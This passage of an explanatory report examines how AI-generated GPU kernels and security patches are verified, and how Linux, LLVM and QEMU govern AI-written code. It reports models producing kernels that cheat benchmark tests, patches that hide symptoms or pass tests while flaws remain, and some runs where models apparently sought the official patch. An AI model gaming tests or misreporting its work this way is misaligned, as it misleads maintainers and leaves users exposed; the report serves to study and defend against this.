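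Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the input shapes and changed the values, running each kernel on the original inputs and then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures. They also turned on a faster mode for matrix multiplication in PyTorch, which users can enable with one line of code. Together, these changes reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

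Most of that fall came from the fairer comparison, against PyTorch's faster mode. On the chains of operations, this change alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs then lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts like the ReLU one are easiest, the extra inputs alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17. GPT-5.5 still produced at least one correct kernel in five attempts on 98.4 per cent of the tasks, and beat PyTorch on 53 per cent.

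Across all seven models, 453 kernels passed the new tests and still ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues then had two language models read these kernels. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four were cheating. All four problems disappeared when the team generated new kernels without showing the models the test inputs. Each attempt was a single reply, and the models could not run their code, so the scores also understate what models can do with feedback. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, in which several agents use measurements from the GPU to improve a kernel, averaged 1.56 times the speed of PyTorch's own compiler on the 100 single operations.

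Language models are less reliable as the only reviewers. Lange and colleagues tuned prompts that ask models to find faulty kernels before the kernels are run. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad kernels, a model using the prompt for numerical errors classified 73 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This accuracy is high enough to help decide which kernels to test first, but too low to replace the tests.

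### Why a search finds gaps that people miss

KernelBench's original tests would catch most human mistakes. An indexing error, for example, usually produces wrong numbers on almost any random input. A programmer trying to write ReLU would not accidentally write code that returns the input unchanged only when its shape matches the test's.

A search tries many candidate kernels and keeps those with the best scores. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but passes the tests. A person who submits one kernel would almost never submit a wrong one that passes, but METR's agent made up to 300 attempts per task, and 300 attempts would give a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Skipping work also makes a kernel faster, so the search is likely to keep the wrong one. An evolutionary search may then put it in later prompts as an example to improve on.

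More computing power therefore makes a weak test less reliable. FFTW's random tests don't have this problem, because genfft doesn't use their results to generate code. Massalin's superoptimizer did select programs by testing them, so Massalin inspected by hand the ones that passed.

Keeping some tests hidden helps only if the search gets no information about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying bug. Their four sets of inputs are now public, so a future model could anticipate those too.

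*Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the Sakana case as a failure of specification. If a kernel is supposed to multiply matrices of any size, its tests should include sizes that the generator has never seen. This would clarify what a kernel has to do, but the paper acknowledges that it would not eliminate cheating. The ReLU kernel, for example, would still pass if every test input were positive.

### Generated kernels in use

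In a February 2025 comment on Sakana's system, the newsletter Import AI (2025) predicted that at least one widely used CUDA kernel would come from AI-driven optimisation by the end of the year. By December, Meta was running generated kernels in its own infrastructure, which handles hundreds of trillions of model predictions a day. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the system that writes them for several kinds of chip, including Meta's own. The kernels passed Meta's correctness tests in all 480 combinations of operation and chip. That result depends on how thorough the tests were, but running in production tests the kernels further, in a way that benchmarks don't. The kernels sped up production workloads by 1.25 to 17 times, and development time fell from weeks to hours.

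Open-source projects are also receiving a lot of this code. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, takes many of its kernels from the FlashInfer library. Simpson (2026) reports in *vLLM Singapore Meetup* that in January 2026, none of FlashInfer's 17 feature categories had dedicated kernels for SM12x, a family of Nvidia workstation chips. By October, 14 did. Monthly pull requests for SM12x rose from 6 to 121, with the help of AI coding agents. Simpson doesn't say how many of these requests the agents wrote or how many the maintainers rejected.

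A good kernel is no use if the surrounding program doesn't call it. In vLLM, correcting one line of the code that chooses between kernels increased throughput by 17.7 per cent.

The most detailed account of checks comes from the software company Databricks. Li, Khudia and Jin, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, describe a system called Proteus, whose kernels for one of Alibaba's Qwen models ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM. They write that early candidates could look better than they were in several ways:

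- A kernel could reuse compiled code from an earlier attempt and so appear cheaper to build.
- It could replay a recorded batch of GPU operations as one unit, while the reference still had to start each one separately.
- It could do well on the input sizes in the visible tests and badly on others.

Proteus now clears leftover compiled code, times both versions the same way and keeps some tests hidden. It cross-checks results with a second timer when necessary, and measures the winning kernels again before building on them. It flags speedups that exceed the GPU's physical limits. Agents can write many kernels in parallel, but each check needs a real GPU to itself and has to run more than once. Li and colleagues found that checking had become the slow part.

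Some of the accepted kernels are deliberately written for particular input shapes. One ran 1.6 times as fast as the reference when processing four requests at once with particular array sizes, and Databricks considers it safe only for that case. The ReLU kernel also checked the shape of its input, so a shape check alone isn't evidence of cheating. A specialised kernel must give the right answer for every input of that shape, and the surrounding program must use another kernel for other shapes.

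Tests of one kernel can't show whether the whole model still works, because small errors may build up across its layers. METR notes that companies also judge kernels by their effect on the whole model. AMD's *GEAK v4* adds a whole-model check to a system that previously measured kernels one at a time.

Kernels written by language models now compete with the best human work. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes how the company replaced its handwritten megakernels, which combine many steps of a model into one program, with code written by agents. The new code produced 2,118 tokens (pieces of text) a second, up from 1,649. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won one category of a 2026 kernel-writing contest with a kernel from a fully autonomous agent. The second-place entry came from people working with an agent.

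### Proving two kernels equivalent

A proof of equivalence covers every input, so a search can't exploit gaps in the test data. GPU kernels are harder to prove correct than the cryptographic routines in BoringSSL, partly because thousands of threads run at once. If one thread reads a value while another is writing it, the result depends on which operation happens first. Such a data race may go undetected in every test and then cause errors on a busier machine.

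In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. They show that it never accepts two kernels as equivalent if they differ, and that it can recognise every equivalent pair within a well-defined class of kernels. They used it on matrix multiplications, convolutions and several forms of attention, the central calculation in language models. The kernels came from people, compilers and language models.

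*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) proposes checking equivalence by enumeration. *RESOLVE* (2026) combines testing with proof and is meant to work with any programming language.

Rounding is a problem for proofs as well as tests. A checker can avoid needing a tolerance by treating all numbers as exact, which makes the order of additions irrelevant. But it would then accept both versions of the sum with 100,000,000, even though one returns 0 and the other returns 1. Someone still has to run the kernel on realistic numbers and decide how much error the model can tolerate.

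## Security fixes written by AI for widely used libraries

Testers can compare a new GPU kernel with an existing version that gives the right answers, but they have no such reference for a security fix because the existing code contains the flaw. The fixed program has to behave differently on the inputs an attacker would use and exactly as before on all others, and usually nobody has written down which inputs belong in which group.

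Language models now write fixes for libraries as widely used as OpenSSL, which secures a large share of the world's internet connections. A wrong fix can break working programs or leave many systems open to attack.

### Why a fix is harder to judge than a bug report

A good bug report includes an input that makes the program crash, so a maintainer can often confirm the bug with a single run. A fix must remove the flaw, add no new ones and preserve what the program already does, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair. The survey cites earlier research in which about 12 per cent of security patches written by people were defective. Of all the patches, 7 per cent didn't fully fix the flaw and 5 per cent introduced a new one.

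Suppose a library copies a key from a file into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length given in the file. The library uses the same copying routine when it opens or imports a file. Someone reports that opening a file with a 100-byte key crashes the program. The project's tests use keys of 16 and 32 bytes.

| Proposed fix | Crashing file | Project's tests | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
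| Refuse keys over 32 bytes | refused | pass | Valid keys of 33 to 64 bytes stop working |
| Check the length when opening a file | refused | pass | Importing the same file still overflows the buffer |
| Check the length in the copying routine | refused | pass | nothing |

Rerunning the crash and the tests can't distinguish the good fix from the two bad ones. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, might, if it happens to try an import. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass all these checks while the flaw remains reachable by another route. An expert can usually tell by tracing the crash back to its cause, but this takes too long for the number of flaws now waiting for repair.

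Maintainers are also short of time. Attackers can exploit a flaw until users install the fix, and a published fix shows attackers where to look.

### What CodeMender checks

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that finds the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case where the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. The patch changed only a few lines.

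CodeMender checks its patches with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes code as it runs. It can also use fuzzing, constraint solvers and differential testing. A separate language model compares the original and modified code and looks for regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch. In 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

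Differential testing is less conclusive for security fixes than it was for GPU kernels. It can confirm that ordinary inputs still give the same results, but when an unusual input gives a different result, someone has to decide whether the fix is working or has broken something.

In the six months to October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 fixes from CodeMender, Google's AI security agent. The published figure was still 72 in July 2026, when *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reported the tool's release to Google's cloud customers. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches projects refused, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from this figure. The commercial version also builds an attack in an isolated environment to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

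Google then connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that a patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests before a maintainer sees it. Google's engineers also review patches during the beta phase. The service sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and other projects can opt out. The patches address only memory errors in C and C++, where a fuzzer can produce a definite crash to test against.

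CodeMender can also make whole classes of flaw harder to exploit. In parts of the image library libwebp, it added annotations that tell the compiler each buffer's size so that it can insert bounds checks. Popa and Flynn write that these annotations would have made it impossible to exploit a 2023 flaw that attackers used against iPhones. However, an annotation that understates a buffer's size could stop the program on a valid image.

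### The AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers prepared 53 challenges from real software, including curl, systemd and the network analyser Wireshark. They planted 63 flaws, most modelled on historical ones. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

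A patch earned three to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. Teams scored less for late submissions and for submitting many wrong answers. A correct patch had to fix the flaw and preserve the program's functions. The organisers tested each patch on every team's proof inputs, which could reach the same flaw in different ways. In the semifinal, a team had needed its own proof input for a patch to count, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

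The seven systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 per cent, according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches in the final took an average of 45 minutes. In the 2024 semifinal, teams had patched 25 per cent of the flaws.

DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task covers more than fixes. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a patch, an input proving that a flaw exists, an assessment of someone else's bug report or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, which includes the cost of finding the flaws and of several teams fixing the same one.

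The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which 12 had patches. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to work on real projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, and earned $830,000. Infrastructure companies were slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

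### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also ran two repair agents on the planted flaws, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. They gave the agents the crashing inputs, applied automatic checks to the patches and had two experts review those that passed. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected them for 20 of those. MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57, and the experts rejected them for 26. The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, with 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

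The experts found several kinds of mistake:

- **Hiding the symptom.** Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting the condition that kept it running.
- **Fixing the wrong copy.** The web server library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file before compiling. Crash reports named the separate files, so the agents patched those and left the combined file unchanged.
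- **Changing the output.** A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave some pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour.
- **Adding a bug.** One patch removed a call that freed memory, so the program leaked memory.

Replaying the crash would reveal neither of the last two, and the functional tests didn't cover them. The more accurate teams tested patches on several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or asked a language model to criticise the patch. Fuzzing each patch for five minutes may have helped one team, Shellphish, avoid wrong submissions altogether, though the team may also have patched easier flaws.

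The security company 1Password ran a larger and harder test in 2026 with newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six recent flaws that needed changes in several places, including ones in Linux and Chrome. The models made 6,480 attempts. The team excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

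| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but unrelated behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not fixed, a new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

Accurate instructions about the cause and the fix raised the share of clean fixes to only 31 per cent, while wrong instructions lowered it to 15 per cent. A maintainer who gives a model a mistaken bug report may therefore get a worse patch than the model would otherwise write.

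More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a Java library, the unsafe component evaluated expressions containing text from users. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the text, which blocks the known attack but leaves the unsafe component in place. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted one.

These results don't give a general failure rate for AI fixes, because the team deliberately chose complex flaws and, in some runs, required the model to write its patch in one go. The same two models also graded the patches, with people reviewing cases where the models disagreed. 1Password has since acknowledged that its settings may have limited the models' performance, and newer models have appeared. Each attempt cost only $2 to $3, including automatic validation but not the skilled work of confirming that the patch is complete.

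Passing tests is also weak evidence that an ordinary bug fix is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 AI patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Differential testing against the human fixes flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, often because it was unclear what the program was supposed to do.

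### OpenSSL in January 2026

OpenSSL's maintainers know what their code is supposed to do, and they used that knowledge when they received AI-written fixes. On 27 January 2026 the project disclosed 12 flaws, all of them found by the security company AISLE with its AI system. AISLE had proposed a fix for each. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* records who wrote the final versions:

| Severity | Flaws | Fix by AISLE | Joint fix | Fix by others |
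|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

OpenSSL used AISLE's fixes directly for five of the twelve flaws, one of them with changes by the maintainer Neil Horman. People outside AISLE wrote the fixes for the other seven, including the two most serious. AISLE says its proposals "informed" those fixes. The maintainers also refined patches and coordinated releases across several versions of the library. Neither AISLE nor OpenSSL's list describes the edits line by line, so it isn't clear whether the rejected proposals were wrong or just didn't suit the project.

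One of the fixes credited solely to AISLE shows how much a reviewer has to consider. OCB is a method for encrypting data in 16-byte blocks and detecting tampering. On some processors, OpenSSL encrypted the full blocks but then went back to the start of the message when it should have processed the last 1 to 15 bytes. Those last bytes stayed unencrypted, and the tampering check didn't cover them. Messages with a length divisible by 16 were encrypted correctly, so a test limited to such lengths would pass.

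The fix for this flaw can't preserve all existing behaviour because it has to change the output for all other lengths. Messages encrypted by the old version would probably fail the new version's tampering check. OpenSSL rated the flaw as low severity because it affected only programs that called certain low-level functions directly.

A fix also has to work in every supported version. Another of the 12 flaws affected seven release series, some with quite different surrounding code. AISLE avoided this problem for six more bugs by reporting them before the faulty code was released.

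People still choose the targets for AISLE's system and review its fixes for prominent projects, although *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that this review rarely changes anything. AISLE says that by OpenSSL's April release, it had found 20 flaws in three releases and written the accepted fix for ten. OpenSSL patched about a dozen more flaws in September, according to Kovacs's *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (2026), and another 16 in version 4.1.1, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

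### Linux, Firefox and FFmpeg

For other large projects, there is more evidence about the number of flaws than about who wrote the fixes. Linux's security team used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, according to the newsletter FAUN.dev. Over three months, Firefox disclosed about 500 more flaws than usual. In August 2026, AISLE reported 21 security issues in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and says all of them have patches.

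Many of these fixes also need backports, which are versions adapted to older releases that people still use. The number of people who can write a correct backport hasn't grown with the number of reports. Some projects have struggled even to read the reports, and curl cancelled its bug bounty.

Several programmes now try to reduce the work left to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which reviewers reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's partnership with OpenAI, in which its security engineers worked directly with maintainers and, in the first week, opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Expert involvement doesn't guarantee that every patch is correct,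 and Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from this programme as a case study in the limits of AI-written fixes.

### Haste and delay

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency added that good security practice, which includes installing updates, would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Delays in installing security fixes therefore leave users at risk even when attackers have no new methods.

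The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, that organisations can cause new failures by rushing to patch flaws found by AI. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. The other outages that month had various causes or no known cause yet, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. One outage shows that the risk is real, but it is too little evidence to judge how common such failures are.

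Keeping a flaw secret while maintainers perfect the fix is becoming less safe because someone else may find it. During the AI Cyber Challenge final, one project's maintainers independently found and patched a flaw that the competing systems had discovered.

How long a fix can wait depends on the flaw. Attackers could trigger OpenSSL's high-severity flaw with a crafted message and no valid key, so every day of delay mattered. Most of the low-severity flaws needed unusual conditions, so a few more weeks of testing would have added little risk. The type of flaw also affects how well automation can fix it. An executive at the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch some common database flaws, but that certain web flaws need human knowledge of all the ways an attacker could reach them.

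For urgent flaws, maintainers can first release a narrow patch that blocks the known attack, then replace it with a proper fix. A second survey of automated repair, also called *SoK* (2025), suggests this use for patches that make the faulty code unreachable without correcting it. This approach only works if maintainers record that the patch is temporary and someone later replaces it.

Organisations can reduce the risk of an outage by installing a fix on a few machines first. This should expose a patch that causes crashes or rejects valid data. It won't expose an incomplete fix, because the system will seem to work normally until someone attacks it.

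## Who answers for a machine-written patch: the rules of Linux, LLVM and QEMU

An AI-written security fix can pass every test and still leave the flaw open, so projects want a person who will deal with the failure when it is discovered. Linux, LLVM and QEMU each have written rules on AI-written code. QEMU, which emulates a whole computer in software and runs many virtual machines, declines such code because its copyright status is unclear. Linux accepts it if a person takes responsibility for it. LLVM also accepts it, but the person must have read it and be able to answer questions about it.

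### What a Signed-off-by line certifies

Linux and QEMU require a Signed-off-by line on every patch, which means that the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Linux introduced the DCO in 2004, after the software company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies one of three things:

- They created the patch, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
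- The patch builds on earlier work, and the licence of that work lets them submit it.
- Another person who certified one of these things gave them the patch, and they haven't changed it.

Contributors also accept that the project will keep a public record of the patch and their name. Each maintainer who passes a patch on adds another Signed-off-by line, so anyone can trace its route into the kernel. The DCO covers the right to submit code, so a contributor can truthfully sign it for code that doesn't work or that they don't understand.

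Code from a language model doesn't fit any of the three descriptions in the Developer Certificate of Origin well. Someone who only typed a request may not have created the code in the legal sense. The code may build on earlier work, but the contributor usually can't tell which. A model isn't a person and can't certify anything, so Linux forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line.

### Why the copyright is unsettled

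Models are trained on public code under many licences, and they sometimes reproduce parts of it. If a model reproduces forty lines from a program whose licence is incompatible with the kernel's, a contributor who has never seen that program could sign the DCO in good faith and still be wrong about having the right to submit the code.

It is also unclear how much of a model's output anyone can own. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes US Copyright Office guidance that applicants should claim only the parts a person wrote, or a person's selection and arrangement of the material. The post argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux came from a model, the project will lose the power to enforce the GPL, the licence that requires companies to publish the source of any modified kernel they distribute.

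That conclusion goes too far for now. A company that released a closed-source kernel based on Linux would be copying a huge amount of code that people wrote before language models could program, and the project's history shows when each line was added. The argument will get stronger as the share of AI-written code grows, although the courts haven't settled the question.

Older kinds of machine-discovered code raise less of a copyright problem. Massalin's superoptimizer had no training code to copy from, so the only question is who owns its output, and a lawsuit over four instructions is unlikely.

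### QEMU declines the code

QEMU adopted its ban on AI-generated contributions in June 2025, after Daniel Berrangé of Red Hat had proposed one in November 2023. The project declines any contribution that its maintainers believe to "include or derive from AI generated content". The argument for the ban was that contributors can't honestly sign the DCO for code whose copyright and licence status is unsettled. The rule's central sentence was still in place on 12 October 2026, according to Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such bans.

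Contributors must therefore keep such content out of their patches. Maintainers can refuse a patch if they merely suspect that a model wrote it. The 2025 text allowed people to use AI for research, static analysis and debugging, as long as none of the output went into the patch. It also allowed contributors to ask for an exception if they could show that the tool's output had a clear licence and copyright status. This would be very hard to show for a general language model but perhaps quite easy for a superoptimizer.

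Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans on AI-generated contributions in November 2026, including the programming language Zig and the browser engine Servo. Some have non-legal reasons. The search engine Meilisearch bans AI-generated content only in outside contributions, which protects its reviewers but makes little sense as a copyright measure. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, cited copyright, quality and ethics in 2024, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The operating system NetBSD treats AI-written code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it.

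### Linux makes a person responsible

In July 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed adding configuration files for AI coding assistants to Linux. Vlastimil Babka called this premature, because it would suggest that Linux officially accepted AI-written patches before anyone had set rules for the people sending them. Lorenzo Stoakes wanted a written policy first and suggested discussing it at the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 kernel developers.

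At the summit that December, the developers agreed that a person must be responsible for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin wrote down the rules, which were published with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a patch to review all AI-generated code, make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility.

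The document now also has instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it and state anything it couldn't build or test. A person must send the results. These steps should reduce false reports.

The rule that caused the most trouble was about disclosure. Contributors had to add a line naming the model and any special analysis tools, as in this example from the original document:

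```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

In March 2026, *[PATCH] docs* added a warning to the contribution guide that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". Enforcement was otherwise up to individual maintainers.

### The dispute over Assisted-by

On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the tags had turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies. He preferred to drop the disclosure rule altogether, but proposed writing only `Assisted-by: LLM` as a compromise.

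Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the patches a model had helped to write if a court ruled against it, or if it turned out that the model tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. He didn't guess whether either use would matter. He added that only about 5 per cent of the commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 had the tag, and that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

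Theodore Ts'o had a practical objection to naming models, which Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes: some developers use unreleased ones whose names aren't public.

Others wanted the tag to record how the model was used instead of its name. One developer, quoted in a reply by Brauner (2026), wanted to know how much the model had done, and gave examples ranging from translating the commit message to writing everything for a submitter who had "no clue" what the code did. A reviewer would treat those two patches very differently, yet `Assisted-by: LLM` describes both. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the uses in brackets, as in `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Brauner doubted that anyone would enforce such detail across the whole kernel and wanted each subsystem to set its own rules.

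Several maintainers used disclosures of AI assistance to decide how to review a patch and how soon. Pinchart (2026) also wanted disclosure, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) or somewhere else outside the permanent history. He pointed out that Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, requires disclosure but forbids tags like Assisted-by.

Disclosing AI use in a cover letter would be enough for a reviewer, who needs to know only when the patch arrives. But someone trying to find every patch from a faulty model five years later would have to search old emails and match them to commits. With a tag in the commit history, they could search for those patches with one command.

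Jeff Layton then proposed removing the requirement, partly because so many people ignored it. Stoakes objected that people break every kernel rule and that this doesn't make the rules worthless (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). But most kernel rules concern things a reviewer can see in the patch, such as its formatting. Babka noted that contributors can deny having used a model (quoted in Stoakes, 2026).

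On 22 July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted Brauner's shorter tag for approval. He wrote that at least one unnamed maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would stop this. Because of these removals, counts of tagged commits understate how many contributors complied. By 7 September the Linux kernel document asked only for `Assisted-by: LLM`.

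Developers agreed to drop the shorter tag after about a month, at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Of the 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3 by then, 1,884 (about 10 per cent) had the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors used language models. Some had never read the rule, and others did not disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

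At these rates, reviewers could learn very little from a missing tag. Suppose AI had helped with half of all patches and 10 per cent of the total had the tag. Of every 100 patches, 90 would have no tag, and AI would have helped with 40 of those. A reviewer who saw no tag could therefore lower the estimated chance that AI had helped only from 50 per cent to 44.

When Pinchart argued that Linux still needed to set expectations about AI use, Linus Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers and write assembly. He wrote that the project would not ban particular tools and that he expected people to understand what they were doing. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that the change hadn't been merged by 16 October. By 5 November, the tag had disappeared from the published document.

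Linux gave up a standard, searchable record of AI use, but reports that contributors no longer have to declare it overstate the change. A separate kernel document on generated content still asks for disclosure, as one reply to Layton's patch pointed out in July, and Levin's proposal did not change that document. The summit also suggested that contributors describe their AI use in the cover letter.

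### LLVM wants someone who can answer questions

LLVM's rule, adopted in January 2026, is mainly meant to protect reviewers' time. Maintainers used to look at almost any patch from a newcomer, because writing one took effort and suggested that the person might keep contributing. With a language model, someone can now send a patch with hardly any effort, but reviewing it takes as much work as before.

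LLVM's policy requires "a human in the loop". Contributors must read and review all generated code and text before asking anyone else to. They count as the authors, must be able to answer questions during review, and must be confident that the patch is worth a maintainer's time. They must also label substantial AI content, for example with an Assisted-by line. The label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the compiler came from a model.

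Under LLVM's policy, agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. Contributors also can't use AI for issues marked "good first issue", because the project keeps these for people learning the code. The project council has approved one exception so far, a bot that uses language models to help maintain some build files.

An LLVM maintainer who suspects that a patch breaks the rules pastes a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. The maintainer can also label the patch "extractive", meaning it takes more from the project than it gives back. If the contributor doesn't improve the patch, moderators can lock the conversation. LLVM removes code that infringes copyright, whatever tool produced it.

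The three projects' rules at the end of 2026 compare as follows:

| | Linux | LLVM | QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | accepted | accepted | declined |
| Contributor's duty | review it, check the licence, sign off | read it, answer questions, judge whether it is worth reviewing | keep it out of the patch |
| Disclosure | requested, without a standard tag | label substantial use | not applicable |
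| After a breach | up to each maintainer | standard reply, label, locked conversation | refusal, even on suspicion |

systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, has a rule close to LLVM's but stricter about thinking. Contributors must plan and understand a change before they use AI for the "grunt work", according to the text that Maiolino (2026) quotes. Those who can't show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust, and systemd may exclude them. Unlike LLVM, systemd doesn't allow any credit that suggests an AI tool owns part of the work.

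### AlphaDev under LLVM's rule

The AlphaDev patch would probably satisfy LLVM's present policy. Its submitters disclosed the use of reinforcement learning, could explain the shortcut and answered reviewers' questions for over two months. It is harder to say whether the patch was worth that much of the reviewers' time, since a person could have achieved most of the speedup without AlphaDev.

But an early version that met the same duties could have lost data with an invalid comparator, even though its developers understood the shortcut for valid ones.

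CryptOpt's developers would have more difficulty. They understand their search program and its checker very well, but nobody can explain why each of the hundreds of instructions in BoringSSL's assembly is where it is. LLVM's policy gives an Alive2 proof as an example of "a strong signal of value and correctness", so its maintainers might accept a proof as a reason to review such a patch, but the contributor would still have to read the code. For long machine-discovered routines, it would make more sense to require contributors to understand the specification and the checker.

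### What a responsible person can miss

Torvalds tested his own standard in October 2026, when he posted ten patches to reduce delays when many processors read the same file. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). One artificial benchmark ran 23 times as fast. Reviewers then found a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which processors act, and raised concerns about how the code let the kernel reclaim memory.

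Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, and he might have made the same mistakes by hand. He was clearly responsible for the patches, but other people had to read them to find the faults. A Signed-off-by line identifies the person to ask about a bug and gives that person a reason to be careful, but it is weak evidence that the code is correct.

The xz backdoor is a worse case, because the responsible person was the attacker. xz Utils is a compression package found in almost every Linux distribution. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and gradually became a trusted maintainer who could publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the usual program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing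 that SSH logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Jia Tan could have passed any test of understanding, since the attack required detailed knowledge of the code. Jia Tan also had a long record of useful patches, but the name was probably invented, so nobody could hold whoever used it to account. Neither disclosure rules nor a ban on AI would have stopped the attack.

### What signed build records add

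Jia Tan hid the harmful code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. But part of the script that unpacked it was only in the release archives, which many distributors used to build the package. Anyone who read only the repository would have missed that step.

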